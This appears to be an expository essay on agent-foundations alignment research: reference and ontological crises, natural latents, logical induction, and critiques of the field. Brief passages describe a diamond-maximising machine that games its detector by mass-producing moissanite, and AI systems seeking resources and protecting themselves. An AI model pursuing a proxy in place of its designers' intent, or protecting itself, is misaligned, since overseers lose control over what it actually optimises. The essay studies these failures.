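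The desire for diamonds has survived this kind of change. People wanted diamonds long before Smithson Tennant showed in 1797 that they consist of carbon. A buyer in 1700 had no carbon in her model of the world, but it seems clear that she wanted the same thing as a buyer today. Wentworth wants to know what distinguishes her from the person who worries about ghosts. He asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

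Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that nobody should settle this by imposing a general rule for matching one model to another. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't, she won't trust its plans even if it has her utility function right. Demski wants the AI to learn how people think, on reflection, they should handle such disagreements. This is sensible advice for disagreements about things like ghosts, but what people would think on reflection is another latent variable, and the AI needs some way to refer to that too.

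### What the number 550 means

Philosophers of language have their own explanation of how the buyer in 1700 could refer to diamond. According to *externalism*, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. On Saul Kripke's version, people fix the reference of a word like "diamond" by applying it to samples, and later speakers inherit that reference from earlier ones. The buyer knew nothing about carbon, but she referred to a form of it because that is what the samples were. The reference of "ghost" was not fixed in this way, because there were no ghosts to use as samples.

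In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to AI. They describe an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. With different training data, the same network could have estimated people's politics or their favourite films.

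Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. They set aside whether such a system is conscious. They also think existing externalist theories depend too much on human peculiarities, so philosophers need to state them more abstractly before applying them to machines.

This suggests an answer for the diamond machine. If its 6s referred to whatever caused the readings it learned about carbon from, then they always referred to nuclei with six protons, and the new model only describes those nuclei better.

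However, the causal history may not determine a single meaning. SmartCredit's programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to earlier applicants, so Lucie's score of 550 could mean either that she is a bad risk or that an assessor would have called her one. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her neighbourhood, the second claim could be true and the first false, and the training history would include both risky borrowers and prejudiced assessors.

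### Selected to track diamonds

*Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and other philosophers developed from the 1980s, is the view that a sign means what it was selected or designed to track. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving objects. A passing fly and a pellet thrown by an experimenter cause the same signal in its visual system. On a teleosemantic view, the signal means "fly" because it helped the frog's ancestors survive by leading them to flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. A theory based only on causes has trouble explaining why this is an error, since pellets cause the signal too.

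Critics object that natural selection doesn't decide between "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". In the frog's pond these were nearly always the same objects, so a frog that tracked any one of them would have eaten equally well. Training a machine creates the same ambiguity. Moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, conducts heat so well that the thermal probes jewellers use to test for diamond register it as diamond. If programmers use such a probe to label the stones they train a detector on, training rewards the detector for classifying moissanite as diamond, even though that is a mistake given what the programmers wanted.

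The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's "Swampman." Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy walks to his house and talks to his friends, but it has no history of selection or learning, so the theory implies that none of its words or thoughts is about anything. Some defenders accept this because they consider intuitions about such a fantastic case weak evidence. If lightning assembled an exact copy of the diamond machine, the copy would make just as many diamonds as the original. Predicting what a machine will do next therefore requires knowing about its present mechanism, and its history is useful only as evidence about that mechanism.

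### Demski's endorsement

In 2023 Demski proposed a formal version of teleosemantics, in which a symbol means whatever somebody is optimising it to match accurately. He contrasts this with the theory that a message means whatever a listener can infer from it. If somebody claims to be wealthy, a listener can infer that she may be lying, but "I may be lying" isn't part of what her sentence means. A liar chooses her words for their effect on the listener, so her own efforts don't give them meaning. Her words still have meaning because other speakers correct mistakes and write dictionaries.

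On this account, meaning is relative to the optimiser. The word "theory" can have different meanings for scientists and for everyone else, and the moissanite detector can have different meanings relative to the programmers and to the training process. But Demski then has to define optimising without mentioning meaning, and he does this using *endorsement*.

Let $P_1$ be Alice's probabilities and $P_2$ Bob's. Alice endorses Bob's belief about $X$ if

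$$P_1\big(X \mid \text{“}P_2(X) = p\text{”}\big) = p,$$

so that on learning Bob's probability for $X$ she would adopt it as her own. Suppose that Alice thinks a stone in a box is equally likely to be diamond or glass. Bob has a tester that is right 90% of the time, and when it beeps he gives diamond a probability of 0.9. For Alice, the probability of diamond given Bob's report is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9,$$

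so she endorses his belief. If Bob reported 0.99 whenever the same tester beeped, Alice would still end up at 0.9 and would not endorse it.

Demski extends the idea from beliefs to choices. Let $C_1(A)$ be the option in a set $A$ that Alice would choose if she were pursuing a certain goal $U$, and $C_2(A)$ the one Bob chooses. She endorses Bob as optimising $U$ if

$$C_1\big(A \mid \text{“}C_2(A) = a\text{”}\big) = a,$$

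which means that she would copy his choice. Reporting a probability is also a choice, and one possible goal is to report it as accurately as possible. So a state of Bob's is about diamonds, from Alice's point of view, if she would rely on it as a choice optimised for accuracy about diamonds. Bob could be a machine, and Alice doesn't have to decide whether it is conscious.

A reader objected that Alice could recognise only optimisers at least as good as she was. A strong chess player wouldn't copy a weak player's moves, but the weak player is still trying to win. Demski answers that Alice can judge a weaker optimiser as if she had less time or information than she does. The overconfident Bob raises a similar difficulty, because Alice doesn't endorse his probability of 0.99 even though his belief is obviously about the stone.

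The quotation marks in the definition stand for a translation that turns a state of Bob's into an event in Alice's model. Another reader called this the hard part, and Demski agreed that the definition needs a translation of this kind. The definition also depends on Alice's $X$ already being about diamonds. It therefore specifies when Bob's states are about the same thing as Alice's, but not how hers came to be about anything. To Harnad this would look like parasitic meaning. The definition may still be enough for an engineer, who already has a concept of diamond and needs to know whether she can rely on a variable in the machine.

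### Natural latents

Demski's definition leaves open whether Alice will find anything in the machine's model to endorse. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that under certain conditions a concept can be recovered from any adequate model. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with completely different latent variables.

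Each latent variable $\Lambda$ has to *mediate* between the observations. Once somebody knows its value, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

A variable is *redundant* across two observations if someone could work out its value from either one alone. A *natural latent* is redundant, and once someone knows its value, neither observation gives them any further information about the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. Someone could work it out from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once they know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one portion give them almost no information about those in a distant portion.

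Suppose a stone is cut in half, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed physical states of the two halves. Either half is enough to show whether the stone is diamond. Bob's latent variable must also settle whether it is diamond, even if he has never heard of carbon. If the variable left diamond and glass equally likely, finding that the left half is diamond would raise his probability that the right half is diamond from 50% to 100%. The left half would then give him information about the right half, so the variable wouldn't mediate between them.

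Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that every mediating variable determines every redundant one. If Alice uses a natural latent, it is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable. They also prove the converse, that natural latents are the only latent variables with this guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which makes it redundant.

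"Diamond" is not quite a natural latent, because the halves also share a colour and the orientation of their crystal lattice. But it is redundant, and the first theorem requires only redundancy. This is progress on ontological crises, because if the machine's new model predicts the two halves as well as the old one did, and explains why they match, then its variables determine whether the stone is diamond even though none of them represents an atom.

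The theorem doesn't specify which function of those variables gives the answer, so somebody still has to find it. The guarantee is also weaker when the conditions hold only approximately, as they usually do. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the experiment. On average, the first batch of tosses leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the second. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

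Small averages like these are less reassuring when a machine is maximising something. Suppose that when Bob's variables indicate diamond, they are right for 999 stones in 1,000, so the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits. A machine that maximises the number of stones these variables classify as diamond doesn't pick stones at random. If the misclassified kind of stone is the easiest to make, the machine may make nothing else.

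### Do the categories depend on the observer?

If everyone's concepts were natural latents, aliens and machines might share many of ours. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell add evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the plausible meanings. Neural networks seem to contain features that people can interpret, and separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations.

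The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, however, argued that two theories can agree on every possible observation and still describe the world in completely different terms. The evidence from neural networks is also weaker than it looks. Most of them learn from text and pictures that people made, so they might share our categories because we had already sorted the data.

The theorems avoid Quine's problem only if Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide them into $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are observations of the stone's two halves, either one is enough to tell whether the stone is diamond. But if Bob takes the stone's photograph as $X_1$ and its weight as $X_2$, neither alone is enough to tell a diamond from a good fake, and the theorems no longer guarantee that his variables will distinguish them.

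So the concept depends partly on the observer. Given the probabilities and the division, whether a natural latent exists is a mathematical question whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But someone has to choose the division and decide which of the resulting concepts matters, because the mathematics doesn't favour diamond over graphite.

### Derived meaning

Searle would say that all of these theories give machines only *derived* meaning, the kind a petrol gauge has because people built it and read it. Demski's definition fits this well, since it relies on what Alice's concepts already mean. Teleosemantics fits less well, because nobody designed the frog, and defenders of teleosemantics think human thoughts also get their meaning from a history of selection and learning.

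Nobody has settled that dispute. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) observes that Harnad's version of grounding concerns reference to physical things, not aboutness in general, and that none of the many proposed solutions seems to explain aboutness in general. Harnad admits that passing all his tests would not guarantee that a system had captured subjective meaning.

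A diamond machine does not need subjective meaning. A petrol gauge has only derived meaning, yet it can be wrong, and a driver who believes it can run out of petrol. But Searle was right that the program alone is not enough. Nothing about the number 6 in a computer's memory makes it stand for carbon, and every account of how it could adds something from outside the program, such as a sensor, a training history, an observer with her own concepts or a regularity in the world. Searle had already made this objection to the robot reply, which also adds something from outside the program.

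A theory of reference provides a standard for calling something a mistake. According to teleosemantics, a machine that fills a warehouse with moissanite may be misrepresenting it as diamond, if the designers' purpose is the one that counts. The machine will carry on anyway, because its actions depend on its detector's output and not on what the output means. To prevent this, the designers would have to build a machine that treats the detector's output as evidence about diamonds and stops relying on it when it has better evidence. That machine would need a goal about diamonds that didn't depend on the detector, and would have to keep that goal whenever it changed its model of the world.

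## Is there a general theory of agency to be found?

Agent-foundations researchers hope to find a general theory of agency that is true of agents whatever they are made of. They hope designers could use it to build, for example, a machine that kept pursuing diamonds through every change in its model of the world. Some critics fear advanced AI as much as these researchers do and accept that machines could think, but they doubt that such a theory exists, or that anyone will find it with pencil and paper.

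### Momentum or fitness

The best-known doubt comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute. He uses it for the mindset that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2 kg trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg trolley and sticks to it, the total momentum stays at 6 kg·m/s, so the pair moves off at 2 metres per second. We can calculate this without knowing what the trolleys are carrying. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much as physicists need momentum, but no simple equation gives a hare's fitness in terms of its basic traits. A white coat hides a hare on snow but makes it easier for predators to spot on bare ground, so the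 equation would have to describe the whole animal and everything around it.

Ngo suspected that intelligence, like evolutionary fitness, is hard to formalise. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the nearest thing to them that anyone has built. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple theory of biology. He offered these points to explain his scepticism, not to prove it. He admitted that people cope with many subjects their ancestors never met, which suggests some general principle. But a species can also thrive in a new environment, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

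Defenders replied that the comparison to fitness hardly matters, since biologists benefit from studying fitness. Critics answered that engineers use physics to build things, such as satellite navigation, which relies on relativity, while the mathematics of fitness has few such uses.

If a farmer breeds only from chickens that are 500 g heavier than the flock's average, and the heritability of weight is 0.4, the breeder's equation predicts that the next generation will be about 200 g heavier. The equation works even though nobody can calculate a hen's fitness from her anatomy. A theory of agency might be useful in the same way: it could take an agent's competence as given and work out what follows. But people who stake their lives on a theorem about a superintelligent machine may not be able to tolerate much error, whereas a farmer can tolerate a prediction that is wrong by 50 g.

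The wiki page lists one version of the question as whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build hierarchies of abstraction on. Programmers can stack many layers of software because each layer almost never fails. If 100 layers each worked 99% of the time, independently, the whole stack would work only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. Breeding formulas are good enough to use once, but not reliable enough to stack a hundred deep.

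Ngo has since changed his mind, writing in a 2025 comment that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism he had criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. When a reader asked for a full account of the change, he could only point to the closest thing he had written. His reversal doesn't weaken the original argument, though he was its best-known advocate.

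### How much philosophy would it take?

In 2019 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the programme would have to solve large parts of philosophy. On this view, even if a theory as clean as Newton's exists, nobody may ever find it, because finding it requires answering questions that philosophers have failed to settle. Researchers have already run into several of these questions, including what would follow if a function returned a different value and how a symbol comes to refer to diamonds.

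Mathematicians can sometimes work without answering such questions. In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard axioms, and statisticians have relied on them since, although philosophers still dispute whether a probability is a frequency or a degree of belief. Demski's definition of endorsement is similar, since it takes Alice's concept of diamond as given and requires only that Bob's match it.

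The manoeuvre works for probability because the two camps accept nearly the same formulas. The camps in Newcomb's problem disagree about how many boxes to take, so they have no shared mathematics to rely on. Nostalgebraist's worry therefore seems stronger for decision theory than for the theory of prediction, where everyone can at least agree on whether a prediction came true.

### Work without experiments

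Most sciences settle such questions by experiment, and visitors often ask agent-foundations researchers what experiments they plan. Altair finds this awkward to answer. In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), he explains that the work is not quite science or mathematics. Scientists look for theories that fit observations, while mathematicians may choose axioms that describe nothing real. Altair is trying to understand something real, but he does it by reading mathematics books, pacing and attempting proofs, and he says he has never thought that he needed to run an experiment next.

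He gives two reasons. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, he thinks an experiment on one could be fatal, and current models don't display what he wants to understand. Second, he thinks researchers already have the facts they need, because people wrote the learning algorithms and know the mathematics of computation, whereas chemists had to discover the laws of matter. Researchers don't yet understand what follows from these facts, such as what fraction of AI systems will end up seeking resources and protecting themselves.

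In the longest reply to the post, a critic accuses him of having no way to find out that he is wrong. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but only observation or experiment can show whether those assumptions describe anything real. The critic thinks people outside mathematics take too much comfort from stories about pure mathematics that turned out to be useful, because nobody tells stories about the much larger amount that didn't. The critic also rejects the claim that there is nothing to experiment on. People and language models are both fairly intelligent and act somewhat like agents, and language models are easy to test. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first really dangerous machine.

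Another commenter compares the field to string theory, which physicists have criticised for studying energies that no experiment can reach. In the commenter's view, agent foundations has the same problem because it studies idealised superintelligent systems that experiments cannot test.

Altair answers that he wants a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he isn't studying idealised superintelligence. He doesn't have such a theory yet. He had been working on it for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. He says he had used "experiments" to mean the sort of thing people do with machine-learning software, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality.

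This is a reasonable thing to say early in a project, but he could say it at any stage, and his readers can't tell whether three years of work have produced slow progress or none.

One commenter did derive a prediction from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. He had expected language models to do reasonably well, without any special training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution. He reports that apparently they do, though he calls the evidence very loose. This counts against the view that the field's ideas can't be applied to real systems. But Solomonoff's theory is about prediction and doesn't cover goals or choices, so it is the part of the subject where success was most likely.

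Another defence is that thinkers have made advances without a laboratory, such as Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic replied that physicists then spent years checking. Schrödinger's example also supports the critic because he drew on experiments in which X-rays had caused mutations in flies.

### A Kantian refutation

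A field's lack of results so far doesn't show that it can't have any. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complains that people who give up on the field fail and leave without learning whether the task was impossible. Its model for a refutation is Kant's treatment of arguments for the existence of God. In the post's summary, Kant distinguished three concepts of God: one that doesn't mention any universe, one of the cause of a universe, and one of the purpose behind the order we seem to see in ours. He argued that these were the only ones and that none had enough content to yield a valid proof, so everyone should stop looking for one.

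Applied to agency, the argument would go as follows:

1. Agency can be defined, to some extent, without mentioning particular facts about our universe.
2. Such definitions come at different levels of abstraction from those facts.
3. A certain list contains every level and every possible definition.
4. No definition on the list has enough content for the kind of proof that researchers want.
5. So nobody will find that proof, and researchers should stop looking.

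The post asserts steps 1 and 2. It describes steps 3 and 4 only as "potentially possible" to show and attempts neither, so the refutation is still only a plan. The post concedes that its list of relevant concepts is far from complete, and it is unclear what would convince anyone that such a list was complete. A notice at the top warns that the post is in an incoherent state during a major revision, and its author now considers this argument the least important of three that the first version conflated.

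The post's comparison with computation suggests that the plan could fail. At the highest level, computation is whatever a Turing machine can do, in any universe with our mathematics. That definition is very abstract, but it is enough to prove that Turing machines and Church's lambda calculus, which looks nothing like a machine, compute the same things. The next level sorts problems into classes by how long they take to solve. Below that is the claim that, in our universe, only problems whose running time grows as a power of their size are practical to solve. The lowest level consists of facts about actual chips and neurons. To find the level of a theory of alignment, the post proposes asking how different a universe could be before the theory stopped working there.

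Somebody has already done step 4 for one definition of agency. "An agent is whatever maximises some utility function" applies in every possible universe, but it also applies to desk fans, so it has too little content to be useful. Anyone who wants to make predictions from it has to add restrictions, such as a short list of possible goals or a limit on memory. This suggests that any useful theorems will be less general. Such theorems may still exist, and engineers would be happy with a theory that worked only in universes with our physics.

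Step 4 also needs to specify which result is to be proved, because agent-foundations researchers want to prove many things, whereas Kant's opponents all wanted to prove the same one. A definition of agency might have too little content to guarantee that a machine will keep its goal, but enough to show that a certain kind of off-switch fails.

### The cannonball

Yudkowsky responds to people who find the work too abstract in his 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. He imagines a world where people build powerful rockets but have no theory of gravity. A visitor asks a mathematician where to point a rocket to reach the Moon. She admits that nobody knows, and says that her institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The visitor objects that nobody plans to travel by cannon, and that she has forgotten about the wind.

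The cannonball is a good problem all the same. Without air or mountains, it stays in orbit just above the ground if its speed is

$$v = \sqrt{gR} \approx \sqrt{9.8 \times 6{,}400{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $R$ is the Earth's radius. A real launch takes more than that, partly because of the air. But an engineer who doesn't know about the 7,900 can't even begin to work out the rest, and somebody who thinks rockets reach the Moon by pointing at it is confused in a way that wind-tunnel tests won't cure.

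The analogy answers the complaint that no real AI will look like AIXI or search for proofs. It doesn't answer Ngo's original doubt, because it assumes that agency is like gravity. Newton could also check his cannonball against Kepler's laws, which came from decades of careful measurements of the planets. Taking away the air leaves most of a cannonball's motion unchanged, but nobody knows what one can take away from a mind and still leave most of its behaviour unchanged. AIXI takes away every limit on computing power, and those limits may be the main reason real minds work as they do.

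### Turing's precedent

Altair prefers a comparison with Alan Turing, who worked out what computers could and could not do before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Computation, like agency, doesn't depend on what a machine is made of. Once Turing had the right definition, he and others could prove theorems without checking them against reality. Altair says Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers.

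A reader who remembered Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing challenged that description. In 1936 Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asks for a procedure that decides whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic. The practical work came later. The title of Turing's paper, which names Hilbert's problem, supports the reader. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version and welcomed the comment.

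The correction matters because it means Turing had a precise question and would know when he had answered it, as he did by showing that no such procedure exists. "What is agency?" is not precise enough for us to know when we have answered it. Turing also had unusual confirmation, because Church and Gödel had approached the same idea by other routes and all their definitions picked out exactly the same functions. Computer scientists who define agents, by contrast, still disagree about whether a thermostat is one.

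In another respect, the Turing precedent fits better than Altair's critics allow. Turing could observe computation before he had a theory of it, because in 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums on paper, and he arrived at his machine by asking what such a person does at each step. Altair thinks that researchers now have a comparable familiarity with agents from a lifetime among people. He also thinks that Archimedes could not have discovered computability theory, since nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But if a theory requires earlier experience of its subject, people who have only met agents no more powerful than humans might be in Archimedes's position when they try to understand much more powerful ones.

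Even a theory of agency as good as Turing's theory of computation might be less useful than hoped. Turing's theory implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. Programmers can still prove that certain carefully written programs behave well, and a theory of agency might likewise help only people who had designed their machine to make such a proof possible.

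A friendlier commenter on Altair's post suggests that agents may have more in common with the living and social systems that complexity scientists study than with computation. In the 1930s Max Kleiber measured how much energy animals use and found that it rises roughly as the ¾ power of their weight, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses only about $16^{3/4} = 8$ times as much. Decades later Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the exponent from the geometry of blood vessels and other supply networks. The mathematics was general and elegant, but nobody would have looked for it without the measurements. The commenter thinks it is an open question whether a theory of agency will be like this one or like the theory of computation.

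### Pricing the digits of pi

The field has one result that both its supporters and its critics take seriously, and it concerns logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person would give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explains why this matters for AI. Let $f$ be the function that takes a machine's next action and gives the goodness of the resulting universe. Choosing well means finding an action for which $f$ is large. Even a machine with a complete definition of $f$ could not work out all of $f$'s values, so it would have to guess sensibly about what follows from what it already knew.

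By early 2016 MIRI had a method for respecting logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. It had another for learning from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π a reasoner would consider an unseen digit equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible. Later that year Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which combines the advantages of both methods.

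"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each day a market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each mathematical sentence. A slow but reliable process proves sentences over time, and a share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is proved. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profit at bounded risk.

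More exactly, let $V_t(w)$ be the value of a trader's cash and shares on day $t$ if the truth is $w$, where $w$ is any possibility that the proofs found by day $t$ have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if $V_t(w)$, taken over all days and all such possibilities, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the market charges 30 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7", for one digit of π after another. A trader sells one share for each digit. It collects 30 cents per share and pays out a dollar when the digit is a 7, which seems to happen one time in ten, so it gains 20 cents a share on average. It can lose at most 70 cents on a share, so if it is willing to risk 10 dollars, it can have 14 unsettled shares at once, and it sells more as people compute the digits. As long as 7s keep turning up at the usual rate, its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep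 charging 30 cents. Its price has to settle at 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

The same rule requires prices to be logically consistent. If "the digit is even" costs 50 cents and "the digit is odd" costs 40, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable market of this kind exists. Their algorithm goes through the possible traders, limits what each can lose, and every day searches for prices at which their combined trades can't gain more than a tiny amount. They also showed that the market's prices come to reflect patterns before anyone proves them, and that it comes to assign a high probability to its own axioms not producing a contradiction within any given number of steps. Gödel's theorem still prevents it from proving its own consistency, but it can assign that a high probability, much as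 people are confident of their own consistency without proof. This is real progress on the problem Soares and Fallenstein called the Löbian obstacle.

Logical induction is also some evidence against the idea that reasoning is too messy for theory. Logical uncertainty seemed to pose many separate problems, but a single condition about traders dealt with a surprising number of them. Nobody had to settle first what it means for a mathematical fact to have a probability.

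But the guarantee concerns only the long run. Suppose the market charges 30 cents for the first million digits and 10 cents after that. A trader that sold one share in each would make about 200,000 dollars, but this profit is bounded, so the market still satisfies the criterion. Someone who has to decide today whether a plan will kill people can't use the theorem to judge how far to trust today's price. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything of interest. And a logical inductor makes predictions but has no goals, so it leaves open what a machine's goal should be and how to connect that goal to the world. So far, it has contributed to alignment a clear standard for one part of good reasoning. Soares reported in 2016 that the work had already suggested new ideas in decision theory, though they were at a very early stage.

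### What outside reviewers thought

The most thorough outside review of the field took place just before that paper appeared. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was considering a grant to MIRI and examined five of MIRI's recent results. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

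Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its view of the agenda's potential was tentative, and it noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, whereas a grant meant to help it grow as fast as possible would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years.

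The reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave assessments of difficulty that varied a good deal from paper to paper. One guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start on a paper about software that reasons about its own proofs. Another thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results of the paper on learning from patterns in a day or two.

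The most useful criticism concerned a forerunner of logical induction. The reviewer pointed out that a system which misses a pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while one that is guaranteed to reason well eventually may be dangerous if it has to act before then. He preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common way of training a program by reward, which tends to overestimate how good its options are. The reason is easy to see in a small case. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher of the two estimates is on average

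$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-1) = 0.5.$$

A method called double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, which brings the average in this case back to 0. It fixed a specific kind of overestimation in programs that people were using.

Soares agreed with much of this. He didn't find either of the papers on logical uncertainty especially compelling on its own, and said they were interesting because they were hard to combine. He didn't object to research like double Q-learning, but thought machine-learning researchers would do it anyway. He answered the complaint that practical systems use rules of thumb and not proofs by saying that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something that doesn't work.

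He traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He thought it would be very hard to align an AI system whose reasoning nobody understood in a principled way, and he thought basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Ten years later the most capable systems are products of deep learning, so basic research seems not to have had that influence. The first belief could still be true, in which case these systems will be very hard to align unless someone comes to understand their reasoning in a principled way.

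MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews are no evidence either way. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of good work in this field and 80% of bad work, learning that they were unimpressed shouldn't change anyone's opinion. But a donor then has only the researchers' own judgement to go on, and Altair's critics complained of the same problem nine years later.

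Logical induction somewhat improved Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), an outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed the work very favourably, and this was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's explanation for the change.

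Dewey published his own assessment the same year, and said he did not consider it the final word. He doubted that this kind of theory would apply to the AI systems people were going to build, and expected more from training systems to learn from people how to reason. Because he doubted the theory's relevance rather than its quality, one good theorem could not have changed his mind.

### The argument in 2026

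Large language models have led critics to ask whether a general theory of agency applies to the systems people have built. On the forum LessWrong in 2026, one writer recalled telling an audience in Tokyo that the field had not caught up with deep learning. The writer argued that a theory of *any* agent was supposed to apply to whatever people built, and people have now built machines that can at least imitate agents. The writer wanted somebody to investigate whether ChatGPT reasons like a logical inductor and whether Claude's network contains the natural abstractions that Wentworth looks for. Discovering why the mathematics didn't help, the writer thought, would be nearly as exciting as success. A reader suggested starting with one of the DeepSeek models whose design is public.

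The same discussion began with a post that made a harsher comparison, likening some alignment writers to the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote equations about desire that predicted nothing. The post complained that these writers take a good metaphor, such as the boundary between a person's work and private life, and express it in mathematics that is more precise than the idea. Others objected that the post accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formality, and asked which researchers it meant. They could name several who define their terms and question one another's assumptions.

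Defenders again said that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. One critic accepted this but argued that present systems still tell us something, because many kinds of powerful mind are possible and the machines people are building now are evidence about which kind is coming. Fernand0's series of posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, rejects any middle way, and one post's title calls the demand for empirical grounding "a meaningless valley of compromise".

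Logical induction shows how hard it is to test this sort of theory by experiment. A researcher could easily ask a language model for the probability of each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π. If the probabilities summed to 1.2, a trader could sell a one-dollar share in each value at those prices, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. This would not count against the theorem, which is compatible with any finite number of such mistakes and is not about language models. Since the criterion is a standard for reasoners rather than a prediction about them, the question to test is whether it is a *useful* standard. That would require comparing many models to see whether those that are harder to exploit in this way are also more reliable at something that matters.
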